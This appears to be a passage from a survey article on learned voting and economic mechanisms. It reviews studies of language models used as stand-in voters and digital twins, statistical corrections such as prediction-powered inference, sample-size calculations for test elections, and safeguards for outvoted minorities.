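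In *DeepVoting* (2024), Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues gave the network summaries of the ballots, taken from social choice theory, instead of raw rankings. The network returns each candidate's probability of winning. One possible summary is a table of how many voters put each candidate in each position. With five candidates, this table has 25 entries whether there are 100 voters or 100,000. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, such summaries allow smaller networks and help them cope with larger electorates. They also limit what the network can learn. The table of positions doesn't record how many voters preferred one candidate to another, so it can't always determine the winner under a rule based on pairwise majorities.

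A network that agrees with a good rule in almost every test election may still behave unacceptably in the rest, for example by favouring whichever candidate is listed first. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) therefore scores trained networks both on accuracy and on how often they satisfy the conditions that theorists set for voting rules. This test is stricter, but it doesn't measure how voters react to the rule.

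The main results in this line of work concern agreement with known rules, the welfare of simulated voters and compliance with formal conditions. They don't include elections in which people voted under a learned rule and then judged it, as HCRM's players did. People might vote differently under a rule they couldn't understand, or try to manipulate it, and artificial ballots drawn from a fixed distribution can't show either reaction.

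## Language models as stand-in voters

The contribution network behind HCRM accepted only 16 numbers from one particular game. A large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can read a description of almost any game or ballot and answer as a participant might. A designer could describe a new mechanism and see how simulated people respond, without first recording real people's choices under a similar one. The model could also read the explanation that players receive, which none of the purpose-trained networks could do.

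Researchers tell the model whom to imitate in several ways. The simplest is to give it a demographic profile (age, sex, education, party) and instruct it to answer as that person. Lisa Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using profiles of real survey respondents, and *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) credits them with founding the approach. A more detailed prompt includes an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers from one person, and researchers often call the result a digital twin. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to fit recorded human choices.

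Language models used as stand-in voters need their own validation because it is hard to know where their predictions come from. The HCRM team could count the recorded games used to train their network and see which endowments were missing. A language model, by contrast, has learned from advice on how people should share money, textbook solutions to games, and reports of famous experiments. Any of these could lead it to predict correctly in a familiar setting but wrongly in a new one.

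A model can also predict a group's overall result well but its members' votes poorly, or the reverse. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes the share of individual votes a model predicts correctly from the group result its predictions add up to. Suppose 60% of a group vote Democrat and the model can't tell which members they are. If it predicts a Democratic vote for everyone, 60% of its individual predictions are correct, but the group appears unanimous. If it assigns Democratic votes to a random 60%, the group result is exact, but only 52% of the individual predictions are correct. The paper's method allows researchers to query the model several times per voter and keep the majority answer, which can make a group look more uniform. If a model answers "Democrat" in 60% of runs, the majority answer across 25 runs will be "Democrat" about 85% of the time.

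### Students and models choose among 24 projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, used the ballots of 180 university students from an online experiment set in Zurich. The students had 60,000 Swiss francs to allocate among 24 projects, each costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs. The team gave the same list and voting instructions to two 2023 models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, and collected 180 ballots from each. In some runs, each simulated voter had a persona based on one student's survey answers about districts, kinds of project (nature, culture or transport) and the importance of cost.

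The team compared individual ballots by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on either. Two random ballots would score 0.13 on average when each names five projects, as in the main comparison. The team compared collective results by ranking the projects by total votes and calculating Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

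| Simulated voters | Match with individual ballots | Match with the collective ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with personas | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Without personas, LLaMA-2 did hardly better than chance on either measure. Even the best individual score, 0.30, is only slightly above the 0.25 that two ballots get when they share two of their five projects. The collective match is better, with a τ of 0.54, which means that GPT-4 Turbo and the students ordered about 77% of project pairs the same way. But the students' own rankings under different ballot formats had an average τ of 0.81, so replacing the students with the model changed the result more than changing the ballot did.

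The personas helped the models a good deal because they included each student's stated views on the features that distinguished the projects. GPT-4 relied on these views too heavily. Students gave roughly half their votes to projects in their own district or preferred category, but the simulated voters favoured such projects more strongly. A student who likes transport may still vote for a park elsewhere in the city, and the simulated voters made choices like this too rarely.

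The models' ballots also varied less than the students'. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved between 2 and 24, LLaMA-2 usually approved about 7, and GPT-4 had a median of 5. Researchers can increase the variety by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no project in common, and reduced the collective match only from 0.39 to 0.37. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be a reasonable compromise. However, a higher temperature makes every simulated voter's choices more random, whereas students differ because they want different things.

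LLaMA-2's collective ranking also changed substantially when the team reversed the order of the list. When they kept the order but reversed the projects' ID numbers, some of GPT-4's least popular projects moved up. The explanations that came with individual ballots sounded convincing in every version, so someone reading them one at a time would not have noticed the problem. The order may have influenced the students too, but the team had no data on this.

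### A city budget and three US elections

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared ballots from six language models with votes from real elections. They emulated 363 elections, based on US national elections from 2012 to 2020 and a 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. In a survey before the Aarau vote, 3,314 residents chose among five hypothetical projects. In the vote, residents distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects, and the researchers had profiles for 505 of these voters. They collected the models' ballots in 2023 and 2025. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, matched individual voters best.

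On average, the simulated ballots matched 84.5% of individual preferences in the US elections, 28% in the Aarau survey and 5.7% in the Aarau vote. Much of this decline comes from the larger number of options. A random guess at a voter's single choice is right 50% of the time with two candidates, 20% with five projects and 3% with 33. The US profiles also included party and ideology, which strongly predict a presidential vote.

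The collective results in Aarau were much closer, though how close depended on the rule used to count the ballots. The usual greedy rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the winners from simulated and real ballots matched by 69.9% on average, which Majumdar and colleagues report as 31.6% higher than with the greedy rule. Equal shares elects more projects, which makes overlap more likely, but its match was still 22.8% higher when the team counted the same number of winners under both rules.

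Researchers have concluded that fair voting rules are resilient to language models' biases. Part of the reason is that equal shares favours cheap projects, which need little support to win. In Aarau, it kept 84% of its winners even when 80% of the voters abstained. If the result changes so little when most ballots disappear, getting similar winners from simulated ballots is weak evidence that the model accurately predicts what voters want. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects would be perfectly resilient because its results wouldn't depend on the ballots. Researchers could test how much the model contributes by counting random ballots under the same rules and checking how many of the real winners they produce.

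Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether models could stand in for nonvoters. They removed the ballots of voters with low political engagement, trust or digital skills, replaced some of those ballots with simulated ones, and measured how much of the lost match with the full result was recovered. For example, if removing the voters reduced the match to 80% and the simulated ballots raised it to 90%, the recovery would be half. Recovery was greater for these groups than for voters removed at random, especially under the proportional rules. But everyone in this test had voted and completed surveys. Nonvoters may differ from unengaged people who vote, and the researchers have no ballots from nonvoters to check this.

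A neural network trained to predict ballots from the same profiles did better than the language models, by 1.7% for individual ballots and 2.9% for collective results. A designer who already has ballots for a decision therefore gains little accuracy by using a language model. Any advantage of language models would have to come from decisions without ballots.

In the US elections, the models also agreed more with voters on the left and less with white voters. Uneven errors like these can reverse a majority even when most individual predictions are correct, as the virtual-democracy examples showed.

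### Digital twins and two-hour interviews

A longer profile might represent a person better than a short one. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions, including questions about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Most of the work used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and the team compared each person's answers with their twin's.

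On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins had an average accuracy of 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, one given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers thus added little accuracy. They helped somewhat in telling people apart, raising the correlation between predictions and people's real answers from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20, but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. No version, including those using newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a correlation above 0.23.

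The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Training a mechanism on such twins might expose it to too few free riders. HCRM's designers avoided this problem by predicting a probability for each possible contribution.

The twins' averages were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations for a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues estimate that this is about as inaccurate as an average taken from ten real people. For a simple question about which of two mechanisms people prefer, a small pilot with real people might therefore be as informative as thousands of twins.

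People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic version. A test on well-known games could therefore make a stand-in look much more reliable than it would be under a mechanism that no one has written about.

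*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for attitudes. An AI interviewer interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Participants also completed surveys and played five economic games for real money, including a public goods game, then repeated both two weeks later. An earlier version of the study used GPT-4o. The latest repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, and the table gives the results from this version. The middle column shows how often each method predicted a person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The last column shows the average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

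| Method | Survey answers correct | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on interviews, surveys and other people's answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

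People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people's retest answers match their original ones. The earlier version of the study reported 85% on this measure, and the combined simulation reaches 92% with the new figures. But giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75%, so a high percentage is less impressive than it looks.

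The improvement over Peng and colleagues may be partly due to the newer model, but the questions were also different. Park and colleagues withheld the answers being predicted and excluded 27 survey questions from the test because they closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one item in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked their participants about new situations, which is closer to what a mechanism designer needs.

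The games are the part most relevant to mechanism design, and the interviews did not help there. None of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices better than the sample average did. On average, the simulations also made choices closer to those that would earn the most money than people did, and giving them more information about the person did not change this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act when money is at stake.

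The fine-tuned model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, had the lowest error of any simulation in the games, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer and was too generous. Uniform predictions like these can have a lower average error than a realistic mix. If 60% of people contribute all 10 coins and 40% contribute nothing, a model that predicts 10 coins for everyone has an average error of 4 coins. A simulated population with the right mix, assigned to people at random, has an average error of 4.8. The first model has the lower error, but it would be useless for training a mechanism because it contains no free riders.

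The simulations also overestimated the effects of treatments in five published experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 for the demographic simulations and 4.9 for the combined ones. Switching from one mechanism to another is also a treatment, so the simulations could lead a designer to expect a large improvement where real groups would show a small one. The combined simulations ranked the five experiments well by effect size (a correlation of 0.92). This suggests that they might be more useful for ranking mechanisms than for predicting the size of the differences between them, though five experiments are too few to rely on that result.

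Such data is also expensive to collect. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. The total was about $63,000, more than the entire HCMD-zero budget of about $40,000. Shorter interviews could reduce the cost, since the model still predicted 67.1% of survey answers after the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript. Designers could also reuse interviews for many questions, whereas recordings of one game are useful mainly for that game.

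### Centaur and choices over time

A mechanism also needs players who react sensibly from one round to the next. Centaur looked promising for this because it was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested it both on predicting the next move and in free-running simulation, where its own earlier choices became part of its input.

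In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options. The first gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds switch without warning after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the next choice better than the original Llama model. But when it made its own choices, it adapted less clearly after the switch, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that now gave fewer rewards. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, not people, so this task shows a gap between predicting choices and simulating them but doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour.

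The other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show this pattern when it generated its own choices, although the task was part of its training. In the other task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes from time to time. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and it made far more errors than people, by continuing to use an old rule and by failing to keep to the current one.

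An optimiser could exploit simulated players who don't notice that the rewards have changed, just as it could exploit players who always repeat their last contribution. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on only three tasks, none of which involved sharing money with others, so they can't tell how it would play the public investment game.

Oh and Gobet (2026) tested whether models of this type use the information in the task. When they hid the content of the stimuli and feedback in the prompts but left the sequence of choices visible, the models lost 75.7% of their gains from training. The models were therefore using the feedback, not just continuing a pattern of past choices. All fourteen fine-tuned models did better than the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. Oh and Gobet regard such models as unvalidated on kinds of task absent from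 their training data, which would include most new mechanisms.

People in groups also change their minds when others give reasons. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that language models changed their positions more often than matched human participants, but in smaller steps. The models also failed to predict which comments people found most convincing. These results give designers reason to be wary of using language models to simulate a debate before a vote, or to predict how members of a discussion group would rank statements, which the Habermas Machine does with its own model.

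### Agents built on a theory

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) started with a theory of how people play and got a more encouraging result. They point out that a prompt can match human data from one game without generalizing to others. If people in a $20 sharing game offer between $6 and $9, a model told to pick a random number in that range will match them, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. An instruction such as "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both games.

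Their main example is a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives a bonus. A player who doesn't think about the other asks for 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The researchers wrote prompts for different depths of this reasoning and found the mixture that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They checked the mixture on variants of the game before using it on new games. For comparison, they tried prompts based on historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types, which could sometimes match human choices in one version of the game but failed on others.

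The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On four new games, their prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than the unmodified model's. The researchers then generated 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the unmodified model did, 1.38 times as much as a game-theoretic equilibrium did and 1.48 times as much as an established model of limited reasoning did. The researchers had built the agents months before creating these games, so they could not have tuned the agents to the results.

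This is better evidence of generalisation than a test on a few familiar games. It also shows that a simulation can be useful without copying individuals. A simulated population used to design a mechanism mainly needs the right mix of behaviour, and it doesn't matter which simulated player corresponds to which person. A system that votes on people's behalf also has to represent each person accurately.

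Predicting play in these games is still far from predicting how people respond to a learned mechanism. The study measured people's initial play, but players in the public investment game had ten rounds to react to payouts and to each other, and then voted. The theory also has to suit the new game. The request game rewards undercutting an opponent, and the behavioural profiles discussed earlier failed badly when researchers moved them from undercutting games to public goods games.

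Manning and Horton can generalise from 1,500 games to the whole family because they chose the games at random. An optimiser selects the mechanism that scores best in simulation, so the optimiser's curse applies, and simulations that are accurate on average across a family of mechanisms may still be inaccurate for the one selected.

Researchers in this area often have a commercial interest in it. Manning and Horton declare a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot, and several members of Park's team founded or own part of Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour. Both teams preregistered their main tests, which limits how much these interests could influence the results. However, Park's team added the survey-based and fine-tuned simulations and the measures of distortion after preregistering.

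### Designing mechanisms with language models

A direct test would be to optimise a mechanism against language-model participants and then let people play and vote under it. Two searches of recent preprints found no 2026 study that did this, but they did not cover journals or news and could have missed one.

*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) comes closest in its aim, but it uses the language model to design rules rather than to vote. The model proposes budgeting rules, which the researchers score on artificial ballots and on recorded ballots from real cities. Recorded ballots show how people voted under the old rule, but not whether they would vote differently under a new one or approve of it.

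In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents manage a shared fishery, propose laws as computer code and vote on them. In some versions the fishery can't support all five, and the agents can vote to remove a member. Laws to remove a member passed nearly seven times as often when they left the choice of whom to remove until later as when they named someone, even when the agents could read the code. People might also accept a sacrifice more readily before anyone is named, but the agents' votes can't establish that.

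Language models would also be harder to use in training. HCRM's training involved about ten million games, or roughly 400 million contributions. A network with 6,500 parameters can produce these quickly, but a language model with billions of parameters would need far more computation. The training method also calculated how a small change in a payout would alter the probability of each contribution. A language model reads payouts as text, so this calculation no longer works directly, and the optimiser would have to try variants and compare their scores instead.

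Designers could avoid some of this by having a language model play a limited number of games under varied mechanisms and fitting a small network to the results. They would then train the mechanism on a network that imitates a language model imitating people, so it would inherit the errors of both. Less ambitiously, they could use the language model to screen a short list of hand-written rules, then test the most promising with real groups, who could reject a bad rule before anyone relied on it.

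## What to test before a mechanism is used

A designer can rule out many bad mechanisms before anyone uses them. The table lists eight tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New players | Player models that memorised the people in the recordings | Changes in behaviour under a new mechanism |
| Held-out mechanisms | Player models that can't predict reactions to a new rule | Errors that appear only under the optimised rule |
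| Rival player models | A mechanism that exploits the quirks of one model | Errors that all the models share |
| Small human pilot | Collapsing contributions, confusion, people leaving | Small differences in votes |
| Paid election | A wrong forecast of which rule people prefer | Harm to the outvoted, and later changes of mind |
| Repeated play | Slow learning, retaliation, late collapse | Effects that take years |
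| Deliberate manipulation | Loopholes that ordinary players rarely find | Loopholes that the testers don't think of |
| Other populations and stakes | Results that hold for only one kind of group or level of pay | Settings that nobody sampled |

### Tests on recorded games

Designers need only recorded games and computing time for the tests in the top three rows. To test on new players, they should set aside whole groups, because the four players in a group react to one another and a model trained on three of them has already learned something about the fourth. Designers also need a second set of unused groups if, like the HCRM team, they use the first to choose the network. The model should run whole games on its own output and beat a simple rule such as "everyone repeats their last contribution".

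For the held-out test, designers remove one mechanism from the recordings, refit the player models, and forecast how people will play and vote under the missing mechanism. They repeat this for each of the other mechanisms and use the average error to judge later forecasts. If the forecasts are typically off by 5 points, a simulated lead of 1.5 points, like HCRM's over its training opponent, is too small to predict a winner. The formula distilled from the common-pool mechanism passed a similar held-out test.

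This test works best when the recordings cover many different rules. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) studied games in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings as punishment. They varied 14 features, such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran one game in each of 320 conditions, then 8 to 12 games in each of 40 new ones. Models fitted to the first set predicted the effect of punishment in the second better than laypeople and experts did. However, the researchers drew the new conditions at random from the same ranges as the old ones, whereas an optimiser may pick a mechanism at the edge of the recorded range or beyond it.

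Testing with several player models is useful because no single way of modelling people is reliable. Tacchetti and colleagues compare imitation with models that infer what people want and assume they pursue it. Both approaches can perform poorly outside their training data, and both may allow several different models to fit the same recordings. Imitation also misses sudden shifts in group behaviour. Their example is the telephone, which spreads slowly until enough people own one and then spreads fast. Models of people's goals are limited because recordings rarely show what people do when a group has not settled into a stable pattern.

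A designer can train a mechanism on imitation players and score it on players that learn from their payoffs, or the reverse, to see whether the results depend on how the players are simulated. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) made a similar comparison across four models. It added five one-sentence behavioural rules to the profiles of simulated participants and measured how each rule changed their contributions. The same rule had the strongest effect in all four models, but the conclusions about the other rules varied by model. A designer with only one of these models would not have known which conclusions to trust.

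Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the models can all be wrong in the same way. In the same study, simulated participants contributed in 84.8% of their decisions before the researchers added any rule, and those who had just been punished contributed no more in the next period than those who had not. A real group that behaved this way would be unusual.

### A pilot that can stop early

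A pilot with 40 groups of four costs at most £1,280 at the HCRM study's top rate of £8 per person, and it can detect large failures. HCRM's lead in surplus over the mechanism trained on rational players produced a t-statistic of 7.96 with 184 groups. The same lead would produce about 3.7 with 40 groups, which is still very unlikely to be chance. But if votes within groups are moderately correlated, the 160 votes carry as much information as about 100 independent ones, and the pilot would reliably detect a preference only if at least about 64% of people held it.

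The team needs a stopping rule before the pilot starts. It might stop if head players' average return stays below what they would have had by contributing nothing, or if more than a tenth of players leave. The team can check for harm as often as it likes, but repeatedly checking for a winner makes a false result more likely. If two mechanisms are equally popular and the team tests the votes so far after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first P value below 0.05, it will declare a winner about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test.

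### How many votes an election needs

The next step is an election in which paid participants choose between the mechanism and its strongest known rival. If the mechanism is learned, the candidates should also include a hand-written rule that does what the network does.

Suppose the designer wants to detect a true vote share of 54.5%, HCRM's result against liberal egalitarian. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the preference), the number of independent votes needed is

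$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.545\times0.455}}{0.545-0.5}\right)^2\approx 970$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The required number of votes grows quickly as the margin shrinks, and detecting a true share of 52% would take about 4,900.

Votes from one group are not independent. The permutation test used for HCRM deals with this in the analysis, but the designer also has to allow for it when deciding how many people to recruit. If each vote has variance σ² and any two votes in a group have correlation *r*, the variance of the group's total is 4σ² for the four votes plus 12*r*σ² for the pairs. Compared with independent votes, the variance is larger by a factor called the design effect:

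$$1+(4-1)\,r$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, and the election needs about 1,550 votes, or 388 groups. At up to £8 per vote, it would cost up to about £12,400.

The pilot can give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If 40 groups give an estimate of 0.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36, so the election could need between about 1,100 and 2,000 votes. The correlation can be negative when head and tail players want opposite things, and the election then needs fewer than 970 votes.

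By this standard, the 1,744 votes between HCRM and liberal egalitarian were enough for the overall result but not for each endowment pattern. With about 350 votes per pattern, a test would reliably detect a preference only if the true share were around 60% or more. HCMD-zero's final test had the equivalent of 330 to 480 independent votes, which gave it at best an even chance of detecting a true share of 54.5%. The test's P value of about 0.06 is therefore unsurprising even if people did prefer HCMD-zero.

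### Correcting simulated votes with real ones

Designers with a good model might hope to hold a smaller election. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining many predictions with a few real observations. Let *f* be a model's prediction for a person and *Y* that person's real vote. With predictions for *N* people and real votes from another *n*, the estimate is

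$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the predicted vote share. The second, called the rectifier, is the model's average error among people whose real votes are known.

Suppose a city has profiles of 100,000 residents, and a model predicts that 60% of them would prefer a new budgeting rule. The city then asks 400 randomly chosen residents to vote. The model predicted 61% support among these 400, but only 54% voted for the rule. The prediction was 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 residents is 60 − 7 = 53%.

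The 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the variances are those of the individual errors and of the predictions. With 100,000 predictions the second fraction almost vanishes, so the width depends on how often the model is right about individuals. If it predicted 75% of the 400 votes correctly, the interval is 53% plus or minus 4.9 points, or about 48% to 58%. The 400 real votes alone would give 54% plus or minus 4.9 points. The predictions have added nothing to the precision.

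*PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can make the original method's interval wider than one from real votes alone. It offers a version that gives weak predictions less weight. The table shows the example's margins under both methods, in percentage points.

| Votes predicted correctly | Original method | PPI++ | Real votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
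| 90% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Predictions about people usually help less than predictions about things. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it. For a question about income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 people instead of 6,653. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) approximates the gain by treating *n* real answers as equivalent to *n*/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation between people that the model explains. Across 83 survey outcomes, conventional models raised the effective sample size for estimating averages by 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less. The digital twins described earlier had an *R*² of only about 0.04, so they would make answers from 400 voters about as informative as answers from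 417.

The larger benefit is protection from bias. Without a correction, 100,000 simulated votes would give an interval of only 0.3 points either side of 60%, which is far too narrow and centred on the wrong number. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as real observations also plan samples that are too small. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found that language models' survey answers had biases of 24% to 86%, which fell below 5% after correction. With a fixed number of human answers, they got better estimates by using most for the correction than by using all of them to fine-tune the model. The same answers can't simply be used for both, because a model makes smaller errors on people it was trained on. The correction would then be too small and, as *Demystifying Prediction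 Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the interval too narrow.

A correction for one mechanism does not carry over to another. In the preprint by Koster and colleagues, HCRM's simulated vote share against the libertarian mechanism was 12 points too low when endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4. Adding the same 12 points to its simulated share against the liberal egalitarian mechanism, with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, would have given a forecast of 63%, but HCRM won less than half of the real votes. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes the same problem in market research, where a language model may capture people's views on paying more for an oat-milk latte but mislead on banning gas stoves.

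A correction can sometimes be reused for another population. If the second city has more old people, but people with the same profile vote the same way in both cities, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can reweight the 400 votes to match the second city's population. If people with the same profile vote differently there, the correction requires real votes from that city.

The method also suits rules that count predicted ballots better than it suits HCRM. The city has profiles of real residents, whereas HCRM's simulated voters judged games played by simulated players. If researchers predicted real players' votes from the games those players had played, the correction would account for the voting model's errors but not the contribution model's. If they predicted votes from endowments alone, and used the same mix of endowments in simulated and real games, the average prediction would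 be the same in both and would cancel out of the formula, leaving only the real votes.

### Longer games, cheats and other settings

An election after ten rounds can't show how people would behave in the fiftieth. In the common-pool study, the learned mechanism's advantage over the proportional one grew over three games, but a longer game can give players time to retaliate or give up. Designers could ask the same groups to return several times and vote after each visit. They could also start some groups with high contributions and others with low ones, to see whether the mechanism can get a group that has stopped cooperating to start again.

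People may also try to cheat. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither learned mechanisms nor the process of learning them is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour, and say one could probably train a participant to disrupt such a mechanism. A designer can try this with little effort by freezing the mechanism and training one simulated player to earn as much as possible under it, though this tests only the moves that the program allows.

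In the investment game, the program has an accurate record of everyone's endowment, but outside the laboratory people might hide some of their wealth. In the earlier worked round, the head player contributed 5 of 10 coins and ended with 8.9 under the liberal egalitarian mechanism. If the head player had declared only 5 coins and contributed them all, the fraction contributed would have been 1 instead of 0.5. All four players would then have received 6.8 coins, and the head player would have ended with 11.8, including the 5 hidden coins. Each tail player would have lost about one coin. HCRM also rewards the fraction contributed, so it probably has the same weakness.

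To find such loopholes, designers can let people declare their own endowments, talk privately and make side payments, and can offer them a bonus for any trick that works. They should then explain the best tricks to new groups, because profitable tricks spread in real institutions.

A mechanism's effect can depend as much on the setting as on the players. Alsobay and colleagues found that, on average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of endowments but lowered efficiency, a measure of group earnings, from 0.71 to 0.63, because punishing costs money. In their follow-up games, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate. The benefit of longer games also depended on communication, so a designer who varied one feature at a time could have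 missed it.

HCRM's players couldn't chat, and all its elections used groups of four and ten-round games. Testing a few groups in each of many settings would reveal more about where HCRM's advantage ends than running another large election in the same setting. Alsobay and colleagues recruited everyone from two online platforms, so their results show how much the game matters but not how much the population does. To learn that, designers need to test people in other countries, people who don't do online tasks for a living, and some groups playing for much more money.

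### When the majority is satisfied

A mechanism could pass all these tests and still treat some people badly. HCRM beat libertarian in every unequal condition, although most head players voted against it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They consider this less of a danger in their game, where the outvoted player is the rich one. More generally, they say designers could add protections to the objective, as laws protect minorities in a democracy. These could either penalise harm (soft constraints) or forbid it (hard constraints). They take no position on whether designers should add them.

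A soft constraint may not protect the head player much. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.2 votes for every coin taken from the head player. A change that takes 2 coins and gains 0.6 votes still raises the score by 0.2, so the optimiser will make it.

A hard constraint is more reliable if it applies to the payout formula itself. For example, the mechanism could return every player's contribution and let the network divide only the growth. The fund is always 1.6 times what players paid in, so it can cover these refunds. In the worked round, the head player would get at least 5 coins back instead of 3.9, and the tail players could still get 7.4 each instead of 7.8. This protection would hold for real people even if the simulated players were completely wrong. A constraint on results, such as "head players must earn as much as they did before", is weaker because the optimiser can check it only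 in simulation. If the minority is small, the recordings probably contain little about how its members behave.

But the guaranteed refund would also stop HCRM from paying almost nothing to low contributors, and those low payments may be why it won so clearly among equals. Someone has to choose between protecting players and winning votes. Koster and colleagues present voting as a way to spare researchers from choosing the objective, but adding constraints gives part of that choice back to them. Researchers would also have to decide whom to protect. The program can identify a head player by endowment, but a player who contributes little in an equal group could also be in a minority, and the program has no label to identify that player in advance.

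Designers should at least report votes and earnings separately for each kind of participant. An election with 388 groups has 388 head players, which is enough to reliably detect their opposition to a mechanism if fewer than about 43% of them support it. A minority making up 5% of voters would cast only about 78 votes, so its opposition would probably be detected only if its support was below about 34%. Designers concerned about such a group need to recruit extra members of it.

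Tacchetti and colleagues recommend choosing stakeholders carefully, selecting representatives by lot, and considering voting rules other than a simple majority. They add that training on votes is only a limited form of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or elected leaders.

### Consent and the power to stop a trial

In their perspective, Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and report that researchers consider their own mechanisms unready for real use, especially for wealth redistribution and public health. Seven of the nine authors worked for Google DeepMind and owned stock in Google, so this caution runs against their commercial interest. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people may respond very differently to an automated system than to a mechanism designed by people. A designer can test this by telling half the groups that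 a computer designed the rule.

A search of preprints found no field trial of a learned mechanism that the people subject to it had voted for. The search did not cover news or government reports, so such a trial may exist. The food-donation system described earlier came close to practical use, but its published evaluation relied on past donations.

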